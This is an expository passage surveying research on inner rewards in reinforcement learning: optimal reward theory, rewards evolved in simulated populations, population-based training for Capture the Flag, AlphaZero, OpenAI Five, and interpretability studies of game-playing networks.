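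A learner with no limits would gain nothing from a separate inner reward. Sorg and colleagues offered this as a conjecture in 2010, and Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) states it outright. If an agent already earns as much outer reward as any agent could, no other reward can improve its behavior. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would have more descendants by caring only about descendants than by also caring about food and sex. Sorg uses their example of people who stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. People are not very good at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal, so a general fear of snakes makes up for poor judgment.

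Inner rewards should therefore help less as learners become more capable. But Sorg expects them to remain useful in practice, because the real world is too large for any agent to model exactly.

### Why the best reward depends on the learner

The best inner reward can even contradict the designer's preferences. Sorg built a grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a fish at 1.0 and a worm at 0.04, but the agent can eat a fish only if it arrives carrying an uneaten worm. An agent with a suitable reward needs about 12,000 steps to learn to bring the worm to the fish.

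For lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best inner reward strongly favored eating worms and strongly punished eating fish, because an agent that learned to fish would have had too little time left to benefit. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best inner reward favored fish and punished worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait. Agents that learned from the designer's own values did not benefit from switching to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps, even after Sorg had added the most helpful constant to those values. The best inner reward also depended on how often the agent acted at random. Agents that did so more often ate their bait by accident more often, so they needed longer lifetimes before fishing was worth teaching.

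A related result holds for language models, which developers often train with a *reward model*, a separate network that scores their answers in place of human judges. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily a better teacher. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a language model currently tends to produce, the language model improves very slowly, even if the reward model ranks those answers correctly. Since language models start out with different answers, the best reward model for one may be a poor choice for another.

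Reward shaping, the usual way to help a slow learner, is more conservative. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards leave the agent's best policy unchanged. Wiewiora later showed that adding these rewards is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, so their influence fades as the agent learns. This is a useful safeguard for an agent that will eventually find the best policy, but it is less useful for the bird that cannot see its worm, because the bird has to keep exploring for its whole life.

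### The slow outer loop as a check

An inner reward may track the wrong thing. Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that this is tolerable as long as a slow but accurate outer loop keeps evaluating the results. An organism or company misled by its inner reward eventually dies or goes bankrupt, and rivals with better inner rewards replace it.

A learner gets little information from a truthful score alone, as the bankruptcy example in the first section showed. Branwen also gives the example of Andrej Karpathy's program that learns the video game Pong. Suppose the program plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. The training method then marks all 2,400 decisions in the won games as good and all 17,600 in the lost games as bad, including many excellent shots. These errors average out over enough games, but the program needed roughly 200,000 games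 to become slightly better than its computer opponent.

The outer loop can improve inner rewards only if it also copies the successful ones faithfully. Branwen points out that companies vary and markets eliminate the worst of them, but a successful company cannot reproduce whatever made it successful. He thinks this is why companies have improved so much less over time than organisms or software. Market selection can also be slow, since a large company may take decades to fail.

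Branwen applies the same idea to pain, asking why injury hurts instead of producing a neutral warning that a person could consider and dismiss. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella had imagined a mind for which running over burning sand towards water would feel good, because it was the right thing to do. Branwen objects that nothing would correct such a mind if its plan were wrong. If there were no water, it might happily keep running until it collapsed. Pain reflects the state of the body whether or not the plan seems good, so a bad plan becomes steadily harder to continue.

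Pain is an inner reward relative to fitness, but Branwen calls it an outer loss because it checks a person's planning much as survival checks pain. Survival, pain and planning therefore form three levels, each faster and more fallible than the one above it.

His best evidence comes from people who cannot feel pain, many of whom injure themselves badly. The artificial pain system described in the first section also supports the view that a protective signal has to be unpleasant and difficult to disable. When its inventors added electric shocks to the warnings that patients had been ignoring, some patients switched the system off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. This is weaker evidence for why pain evolved, and chronic pain shows that a signal nobody can switch off may do harm for years without protecting anything.

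### What the framework leaves open

Singh and colleagues deliberately left open how a search would find the best reward function. They tried every candidate in turn, which is possible only when there are few, and averaged each result over many simulated lives. A finite list of candidate rewards always has a best one, but evolution or a training algorithm might not find it. In the hungry-thirsty world, only a narrow range of thirst penalties beat the best fitness-based reward, so a search could easily miss that range or stop at a worse reward. Sorg also notes that his demonstrations of the benefit ignore the effort of finding the reward.

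The choice of candidate rewards matters too. Sorg shows that if the reward can depend on everything the agent observes and does, it can specify any behavior, for example by giving 0 for the action the designer wants and −1 for every other action. Finding the best reward is then the same as finding the best behavior. The hungry-thirsty result avoids this problem because its rewards could not depend on location, so they could not specify a route to the water. But the experimenters chose this restriction, and they also chose to offer the bird a bonus for novelty.

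*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced testing every candidate reward with a method that improves the inner reward in small steps while the agent is running. The designer must still provide a reward function with adjustable parameters and a planner that uses it to choose actions. A network trained only on wins and losses starts with neither, and it may improve for a long time by learning better moves without ever forming an inner reward.

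## Reward functions that evolve in simulated populations

Singh and colleagues searched for good inner rewards by testing every candidate on a list. Other researchers have used a process closer to natural selection, in which agents inherit a reward function with small random changes, learn from it while they live, and pass it on if they reproduce.

### Ackley and Littman's two networks

Ackley and Littman built the best-known early example in 1991, and *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes it in detail. Agents move around a grid with food, predators and hiding places. They die if they run out of energy or a predator catches them, and they can reproduce once they have stored enough energy. The experimenters never calculate a fitness score, so selection works only through these births and deaths.

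Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns whatever the agent senses into a number for how good its situation is, and its weights stay fixed from birth. The action network chooses the next move, and its weights change as the agent learns. An agent inherits its evaluation network and the starting weights of its action network. The learning signal at each step is the change in the evaluation:

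$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent senses at time $t$, and $E$ is the evaluation network's output. If a step towards a plant raises the evaluation from 0.3 to 0.5, the signal is 0.2, and the agent becomes more likely to make that move again in a similar situation. Stepping back gives a signal of −0.2.

$E$ and its changes resemble a value estimate and its prediction error, but the change in $E$ is an inner reward because nothing ever corrects $E$. An agent born with an evaluation network that rates predators as good will keep learning to approach them until one eats it. Unlike V(C) in the first section's toy game, $E$ does not predict any reward the agent receives, so it cannot fade when a reward stops.

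Ackley and Littman measured how long populations survived. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest on average. Those with learning alone lasted nearly as long, and those with evolution alone died out far sooner.

The original report gave no measure of how much the results varied and left out details such as the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) therefore rebuilt the world and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps.

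| Agents | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement, no network | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The original three ranked in the same order, but evolution alone did slightly worse than moving at random. Two thousand steps is very little time for evolution, and some of the original results came from runs of more than three million steps.

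Neither experiment isolates the effect of the inner reward. Agents with both evolution and learning can inherit a better action network as well as a better evaluation network, so their 60-step lead over learning alone may come partly from inborn behavior. A fairer comparison would let agents inherit the evaluation network but start life with a random action network. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried replacing both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. With learning alone, these populations survived for 1,149 steps, longer than populations using neural networks with both evolution and learning, so in runs this short, the choice between rules and networks mattered more than whether anything in the agent had evolved.

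The long original runs also suggest that selection may stop preserving an inner reward once the behavior it teaches has become innate. In early generations, the genes that made the evaluation network rate nearby food as good hardly varied between agents, which suggests that selection was preserving them. The genes for the action network's starting response to food varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a behavior that animals at first have to learn becomes innate over generations. An agent that is born walking towards food has little need for a reward for getting closer to it. Mitchell and Forrest note that nobody had fully analyzed the effect or measured its strength.

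Ackley and Littman also described "shielding", where good inborn behavior protects a bad evaluation network from selection. An agent can survive with an inner reward that would teach it the wrong things because it already acts well without learning.

### Evolving the reward alone

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved only the reward. He used genetic programming, which produces small computer programs by repeatedly altering the ones that score best. Each program was a reward function for agents in the hungry-thirsty world of the previous section. Its score was the fitness those agents earned by eating, measured across a range of environments.

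The best evolved program beat the best reward that Singh and colleagues found, although it used the same two inputs, hunger and thirst. It could assign any number to a condition, while the earlier search tried only a fixed set of values. When Niekum added the agent's position as an input, the search progressed more slowly for about ten generations and then slightly better. Adding two or four meaningless random numbers slowed the search only a little.

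This eases the worry that a search would miss the narrow range of useful thirst penalties. But these were early results in a very small world, and the experimenter still had to calculate the fitness score that guided the search.

### Rewards for food and effort

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates evolution without a fitness score. Its agents are discs that move around a walled area using two motors and eat food by touching it. Each food item gives 1 unit of energy. An agent uses 0.001 units per step at rest and more when it moves, so one item lasts at most 1,000 steps. Agents are more likely to die as they age or run low on energy, and more likely to produce a child when they have more energy. The child starts with 40 percent of its parent's energy.

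It also inherits two numbers, which set its reward at every step:

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + c\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of items just eaten, $|a_t|$ is how hard the motors are pushing, and $c$ is fixed at 0.01 because agents move at every step but seldom eat. The weights $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$ start close to zero and mutate randomly at each birth. The neural network that controls the motors starts with random weights in every newborn, so agents inherit no skill and have to learn to find food, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with $r_t$ as the reward.

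In all five runs of this world, each lasting about ten million steps and 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food became positive, and in most agents its weight exceeded 4. Mutation alone would have sent the weights in every direction, so selection through births and deaths must have caused this. These runs are the clearest demonstration so far that a sensible inner reward can evolve from almost nothing when no one scores the agents.

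In three runs, the reward for effort became slightly negative, as one would expect if it works like fatigue and saves energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, so exertion was rewarding in itself. Even when food and effort have equal weights, the reward from moving can easily exceed the reward from food, because an average agent eats only about once in 1,000 steps but can collect reward for effort at every step.

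Kanagawa and Doya suspect that the positive reward for moving helps newborns by getting them to explore. An agent that has never eaten can learn only from its own movement. Once it has learned to find food, the same reward makes it waste energy. This fits the previous section's finding that the best inner reward depends on the learner's limits, but here a single fixed reward has to work both before and after the agent learns to find food.

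The rewards that evolved also depended on the environment. When food clusters moved from corner to corner, the reward for effort was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was plentiful, neither reward evolved much. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, since agents could live well whatever they found rewarding. Longer lifespans may also have contributed. Agents in the smallest and richest world lived about nineteen times as long as those in the standard one, so evolution probably had fewer generations in which to act.

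Other runs added a second kind of food with its own evolving reward weight. In one version, this was poor food worth 0.2 units of energy, and the reward for it ended up anywhere from mostly negative to positive, depending on the run. A negative reward might help agents save their effort for better food. In the other version, the second food was a poison that took energy away, yet the reward for eating it became positive in most runs, which saving effort cannot explain. The agents still survived, with an even larger reward for normal food.

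Selection evidently constrained the reward that mattered most for survival much more tightly than the others. An inner reward can stay wrong for hundreds of generations if the error does little enough harm.

### Fear, company and pitfalls

A more dangerous world should produce sharper rewards, because an animal cannot learn from being eaten and needs an earlier signal to learn about predators. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators that hunt the food-eating agents. Each prey and predator inherited four reward weights, for eating, effort, closeness to prey and closeness to predators. A negative weight on closeness to predators serves as fear.

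In three of five runs, most prey evolved fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for being near predators and a strong positive reward for being near other prey. The researchers propose that living in groups protected these prey well enough to make fear unnecessary.

About halfway through one run, the prey split into two lineages. One found company rewarding and gathered in larger groups. The other was more solitary and turned away more sharply when it met a predator. This fearful lineage eventually outnumbered the other. Newborns start with random networks, so the lineages could not have inherited these habits directly, and their different rewards are the most likely cause.

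When the researchers gave predators wider mouths, which made them better hunters, prey evolved more fear and a stronger liking for company. The predators with the widest mouths mostly evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint kept them from wiping out their prey, citing a run in which predators with strong rewards for hunting died out after the prey population crashed. But a predator that holds back bears the whole loss and shares the benefit with its competitors, so selection on individuals should usually work against restraint. On average, fewer than 25 predators were alive at a time, and in a population that small, chance can strongly affect which traits spread.

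In a simulated world with fixed pitfalls and no predators, touching a pitfall drained 10 units of energy, as much as ten items of food provided. The population survived in five of seven runs, and in all five the agents surprisingly evolved a positive reward for being near pitfalls. Food tended to accumulate around the pitfalls, and a well-fed agent could survive touching them several times.

The choice of inputs may have contributed to this. The agents could see food, but their reward function had no term for seeing it, only for eating it. Of the things evolution could attach a reward to, a pitfall was the closest to a sign of food. If evolution could have rewarded approaching food, the pitfall weight might have evolved differently.

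### Rewards that mothers revise

Mutations don't depend on what an agent has experienced. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), a method in which a mother's experience changes the reward function she passes on. Biological genes don't work this way, though Bailey compares some short-term adaptation in animals to cultural inheritance.

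Each agent has separate rewards for eating, reproducing, avoiding pain and collecting several kinds of item. It also inherits an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. When it gives birth, the method compares that expectation with the reward it has actually collected. If a mother was expected to have collected a total reward of 4 from coins by her age and has collected 6, her offspring get a slightly larger reward for coins and a higher expectation. If she has collected less than expected, they get a smaller reward and a lower expectation. Only the reward for avoiding pain never changes.

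By itself, this rule would push offspring further towards whatever their mother did unusually often, good or bad. Selection makes it useful, because mothers who waste their time have fewer offspring and so their revisions spread less.

In the main test, the agents began with a reward of 0.3 for picking up coins, which gave them no benefit. Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins. Agents with fixed rewards spent more and more time collecting coins, and their populations starved or failed to reproduce.

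| Agents | Populations that survived a slower rise in coins | A faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and evolving bodies, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, revised rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning and evolving bodies, revised rewards | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In the surviving populations, the reward for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. The other populations died out despite being able to learn, because learning only made them better at earning the reward they had. When coins increased quickly, populations did worse if bodily traits such as size and lifespan could also evolve, perhaps because harmful mutations weakened the population before the rewards could adjust.

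When Bailey made the coins work like vitamins, which gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for coins rose to its maximum of 1 and the reward for ordinary food fell. When the coins were mildly poisonous, their reward dropped to about 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived. No populations survived when the poison was stronger and its supply rose faster. In another test, agents that had never encountered coins started with a coin reward of 0.001. This reward stayed near zero when the coins were useless and rose to 1 when they worked like vitamins.

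Bailey helped these agents considerably by choosing their starting rewards by hand. These included 1 for each birth and −1 for dying early, which are already close to fitness. All the agents also shared one neural network, trained on everyone's experience, so each agent learned from the others' revised rewards as well as its own.

### What evolved and what the designers supplied

The rewards in these experiments easily pass most of the first section's tests, because the experimenters designed them to. Anyone can read an agent's reward weights directly. The rewards drive learning because a learning algorithm takes them as its input. They also persist without any outer reward, because the agents in the food-and-effort world never receive a score and would keep learning from their inherited weights if births and deaths stopped. The evidence for steering is less direct, and the best of it comes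 from the two lineages of prey.

Each agent therefore has a reward module whose contents evolved, but how much the designers left to evolution varied a great deal. In the food-and-effort world, the designers had already decided that an agent could find only eating and exertion good or bad, so evolution had just two numbers to set. Bailey's agents could revise only the rewards already on their list, and he leaves open how they might add a new one. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network could rate anything the agent sensed, and Niekum's programs could in principle compute any function of their inputs, so both left more to evolution.

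Evolution arguably did create a reward where there had been none, since an agent with both weights at zero would get the same reward whatever it did and would learn nothing from it. Selection turned that into a strong reward for food. But the part that counted the food, the formula that added up the reward and the algorithm that learned from it were all in place beforehand. Evolution only changed the weights, which is much easier than building a reward in a network without those parts.

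Most of these experiments also started every newborn with a random network, so a lineage could pass on better behavior only by passing on a better reward. Ackley and Littman's agents could also inherit good behavior directly, and over time this inherited behavior seems to have made the reward for approaching food less important. Similarly, a game-playing network's weights carry over from one game to the next during training, so the outer loop can improve its moves directly, without any inner reward.

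## Game-playing agents trained on winning and losing

An outer loop can improve an agent's moves directly and search for a better inner reward at the same time. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how the AI laboratory DeepMind combined the two in agents that play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena.

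Each team has a base with a flag. To score, a player must touch the opposing team's flag, carry it home and run into its own team's flag while that flag is at the base. Players can also "tag" opponents, which makes them drop any flag they carry and sends them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map changes from game to game, and each agent sees only a small picture of what is in front of it.

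An agent makes 4,500 decisions in a game, each a choice among 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging, and the game ends in a single result, so it is hard to work out which decisions deserve the credit. Discounting makes this harder. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a win counts for 37 percent of its full value 100 steps (about seven seconds) before the end, 1 percent thirty seconds before the end, and about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ of its full value at the start of the game. Agents early in training have a further problem, because two teams that never bring a flag home draw every game, and a draw gives a reward of zero.

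### Two objectives

The game program recognizes 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture. Each agent has a table $\mathbf{w}$ that assigns a number to each event, and it learns from those numbers by reinforcement learning. A second, slower process adjusts the table:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi \mid \mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}(\rho_t)\right]$$

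$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}, \phi) = \mathbb{P}\left(\text{the team of } \pi^{\mathbf{w},\phi} \text{ wins}\right)$$

$J_{\text{inner}}$ is the expected discounted inner reward for an agent with policy $\pi$ over a game of $T$ steps, where $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$. $J_{\text{outer}}$ is the probability of winning. In the second formula, $\phi$ stands for the settings of the learning algorithm, such as the size of its corrections, and $\pi^{\mathbf{w},\phi}$ is the policy an agent learns from table $\mathbf{w}$ under those settings. A table is good if agents that learn from it win, regardless of how much inner reward they collect. This is the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues, with winning as the fitness.

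Testing every possible table was out of the question, so the researchers used *population-based training*, which works as follows:

1. Thirty agents start with random networks and random reward tables. The designers decide whether each event is good or bad, and a random draw between 0.1 and 10 decides how good or bad.
2. For each game, the system picks one agent at random and fills the other three places mostly with agents of similar skill, so that the result is uncertain.
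3. After playing, each agent adjusts its network to earn more of its own inner reward.
4. The system rates every agent from its wins and losses, using the Elo system familiar from chess. From time to time it compares two agents and estimates how often a team of one would beat a team of the other. If the gap is large enough, with the threshold set at 70 percent, the weaker agent takes over the stronger one's network, reward table and settings.
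5. Each reward weight and most of the settings then have a 5 percent chance of going up or down by 20 percent. The altered agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

Four small increases in a row double a weight. Each agent played about 450,000 games, enough for hundreds of rounds.

Unlike the newborns in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, the copy inherits both the stronger agent's reward table and everything that agent has learned. This saves a great deal of time, but a poor reward table can spread because it happens to belong to a skillful agent, a form of the shielding that Ackley and Littman described.

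### What the evolved reward added

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) plot the agents' ratings over training in *Capture the Flag*, a later account of the same project.

| Reward the agent learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| Winning, drawing or losing only | Stayed near the level of random play, about 500 Elo |
| Quake's standard points | Levelled off below strong human players |
| Evolved inner reward | Passed average humans after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000, and ended near 1,600 Elo |

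This is the best-known evidence that an evolved inner reward can succeed where the outer reward fails, but the three agents differed in more than their rewards. The most successful one also had a memory that worked at two speeds and trained in a population, while the other two played only against copies of themselves. In a separate test that comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward, the researchers put pairs of trained agents on maps without opponents and counted the flags they captured.

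| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Standard points, no population | 9 |
| Standard points, population | 14 |
| Evolved reward, population | 23 |
| Evolved reward, population, two-speed memory | 37 |

The second and third agents differ only in their reward, so evolving the reward raised the count from 14 to 23. The two-speed memory increased the count by even more, at least in this test, which measures navigation and teamwork but not fighting.

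The standard points were also a fairly weak baseline. Quake awards 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate does, 2 for tagging a flag carrier and 1 for a few lesser successes, with no penalties. The game's makers chose these numbers for a scoreboard, and a designer who tuned them for a learning agent might have closed part of the gap. The agent that learned from winning alone had a discount factor that gave the final result almost no weight for most of the game. Its failure shows that this particular agent could not learn from winning, but it doesn't show that every agent would fail.

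In tournaments with 40 human players, teams of two evolved-reward agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. The agents reacted faster and aimed better, hitting with 80 percent of their tags compared with 48 percent for people. They still won more often than people when the researchers cancelled enough of their tags to lower their accuracy to the human level. Later agents saw everything with a delay of about a quarter of a second, and strong human players beat them only 21 percent of the time.

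Two professional game testers had more success. They practiced against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map, drew the routes the agents preferred, and after six hours could win consistently by avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 percent of the time, even after twelve total hours of practice. Avoiding the routes kept working on the single map because the agents' networks no longer changed. The agents' reward tables included a penalty for conceding a flag, but by then the penalty no longer produced any learning. Their inner reward had driven learning during training, so it passes the teaching test only for that period.

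### Which events the agents came to prize

Early in training, the evolved tables gave a large reward for picking up the opposing team's flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. The agents also spent more time defending their base late in training, as one would expect from the larger penalty.

The order makes sense because a beginner that never touches a flag cannot capture one, so it needs a reward for picking flags up. An experienced agent picks up flags anyway and has more to gain from learning to stop its opponents. Population-based training can follow this shift because it changes the reward while the agent learns, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's agents kept one reward for life. It is unclear how much that flexibility helped, since no comparison agent was trained with the final reward weights fixed from the start.

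The main limit on what emerged is that the designers supplied the list of events, so no agent had to discover that a flag capture was worth rating. The 2019 account describes the agents as learning "from a single reinforcement signal per match", but that is true only of the outer loop. During play, the game program detected each capture and each tag, and the table converted them into reward.

The designers also fixed the sign of every weight, so the search chose only the 13 magnitudes. It raised or lowered weights by 20 percent, which can never turn a penalty into a reward, so nothing like the surprising liking for pitfalls in the previous section could have appeared here. Researchers have also learned reward functions for Atari games using gradients instead of copying and mutation, but they too built the reward module into the design.

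### AlphaZero learned without an inner reward

DeepMind had already trained a program, AlphaZero, to superhuman strength without an inner reward or a list of good events. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and trains by playing against itself. Its only reward is the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

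AlphaZero's network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability $\mathbf{p}$ for each possible move, and a value estimate $v$, which predicts $z$. Before each move, a search uses both to explore possible continuations and produces a revised set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

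The $(z - v)^2$ term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. If $v$ was 0.2 in some position and the program went on to win ($z = 1$), this term is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ from growing too large. Every position in the game uses the same undiscounted result.

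The middle term helps the program learn despite so little reward. Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 70 percent and a quiet move 30 percent. The search explores both and finds that positions after the capture have an average $v$ of −0.4, while those after the quiet move average 0.3. It therefore spends most of its effort on the quiet move, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ might be 10 percent for the capture and 90 percent for the quiet move. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards these numbers. This gives the program a specific correction for one move, even though no reward followed that move.

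After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero's internal value estimate rates capturing a queen highly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tried to predict this estimate from concepts that human players use. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, the pieces each side still has. King safety and mobility became important only much later. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that versions trained under altered rules of chess valued the pieces differently.

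These ratings are forecasts, so they change with the rules and the level of play. If taking the queen lets the opponent checkmate two moves later, an accurate value estimate drops. A program with an inner reward for capturing queens would still receive that reward, and would have to learn from its defeats that the reward is sometimes not worth having.

### OpenAI Five and the hand-made alternative

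OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game takes about 20,000 steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 after ten months of training, and then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

Its designers wrote the reward by hand at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and made only small changes later. Each hero received 5 points for winning, 6 for destroying a barracks, and 0.006 for each unit of gold. It lost 1 point for dying and 0.6 for killing an enemy hero. The designers subtracted points for kills because a kill also brings gold and experience, and they thought the combined reward was too high.

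The designers also adjusted how far the heroes shared their rewards. If $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average, the hero's final reward was

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

They started with $\tau$ at 0.3, so that each hero learned mainly from its own actions, and raised it by hand as the heroes improved. In Capture the Flag, population-based training adjusted the reward automatically as the players became more skillful.

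Berner and colleagues call the extra rewards important for successful training. In a smaller experiment, they also trained an agent only on winning and losing, and were surprised that it worked. The agent reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 0 for random play, about 100 for a simple hand-written program, and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the full reward and played the opening poorly, but it coordinated fights well near the end of the game.

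This is the most important counterexample to the idea that long games require an inner reward. The discount factor in the Dota 2 experiment was 0.99996, so a win 20,000 steps away still counted for 45 percent of its value. In Capture the Flag, where games were much shorter, a win counted for practically nothing at the start. Dota 2 also has no draws, and computer-controlled fighters keep attacking each base, which probably helps even clumsy players finish a game. The two projects differed in many other ways, including what the agents could see, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. But the rarity of the reward alone can't explain why the win-only agent failed in Capture the Flag.

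### When a value estimate can replace an inner reward

When no reward arrives, the prediction error is $\gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$, so an agent with a good value estimate still gets feedback at every step and can improve its play without a separate reward for progress. The agent also keeps correcting its estimate from real results, whereas Ackley and Littman's agents could not correct the evaluations they inherited.

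A value estimate can itself serve as a reward. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fit a simple formula that estimates value from features of the situation, then reward the agent when the estimate increases. This form of reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In a small task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the method made learning faster and more stable, and the formula identified having the passenger on board as an important step.

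The substitution fails before a team has won or lost any games, because the team has no basis for telling a promising situation from a hopeless one. A reward for picking up a flag, by contrast, works the first time an agent happens to pick one up. The substitution also fails when discounting makes distant results count for almost nothing. AlphaZero can partly make up for these problems by searching ahead, but only because it has the exact rules. The Capture the Flag agents had no model of their game to search with.

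A value estimate also depends on the reward it forecasts. In Capture the Flag, it predicted the evolved inner reward, while in OpenAI Five it predicted a hand-made reward. Berner and colleagues had to add a separate output to OpenAI Five to predict who would win. Its predicted chance of winning dropped when it lost three heroes in quick succession early in its first game against the champions.

Recent work on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, shows how closely a value estimate can resemble an animal's reward and where the two differ. The agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 points with each unit of health. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) varied one detail of a situation at a time and recorded how the trained agent's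 value estimate changed.

In 82 percent of cases, nearby water raised the estimate most when the agent was low on both water and health. In 96 percent of cases, the estimate was higher when a diamond was in view and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it than in any of the three alternatives, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. An observer might interpret these patterns as thirst and a desire for diamonds.

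But the estimate fell to nearly zero as the agent used up its achievements, because little reward remained. In 69 percent of episodes the agent walked into lava, either at that point or sometimes earlier, and nearly always when its food, water or energy was running low. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, while starvation takes away health a little at a time. An agent in full health also can't gain reward by staying alive once it has finished its achievements. If it loses a unit of health and recovers it ten steps later, the discounted total is $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about −0.01. The behavior stopped when the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying.

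The agent valued water because staying alive let it earn more points, so water lost its value once there were no points left to earn. With an inner reward for drinking, the agent would still have been rewarded for drinking whenever it became thirsty.

### What researchers have found inside trained players

Jaderberg and colleagues used probes to look for 200 facts about the game in the activity of their Capture the Flag agents. Some artificial neurons responded almost exclusively to one fact, including one that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Nobody had trained the agents to represent these facts. An inner reward would need such representations, because an agent can only reward events that it can detect, but detecting an event does not imply valuing it.

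The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game without a built-in model of it or a planning procedure. They trained probes on the network's internal activations to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the first move.

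These routes are plans that the network follows. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal activity to erase the short route and mark the start of the long one. When they did this to the agent's own path, it took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. For the paths of boxes, the change worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Random changes of similar size worked far less often. The plans also improved when the network had extra time before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the network often paces about, which gives it that time.

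Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain parts of the network's memory each represent a direction of movement and hold one value for every square of the board. Learned connections extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a route runs into a wall, negative values appear and spread back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can take over. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

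Those negative values are the nearest thing to an internal "bad" that anyone has traced in detail in a game-playing network. The network computes them without anyone having designed them, and they change what it does. But they are evaluations rather than rewards, because they judge a plan for the current puzzle and the network's weights stay the same whether the plan succeeds or fails. A recurrent network can still learn through its memory, as the maze network in the first section does. An experimenter could test for this by marking a harmless square as bad for a few moves, then stopping and checking whether the network kept avoiding it for the rest of the level. Bush and colleagues erased the short route again at every step, so their experiment tests whether the intervention steers the network, but not whether the network learns from it.

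## Learning a reward function or a learning rule by gradient

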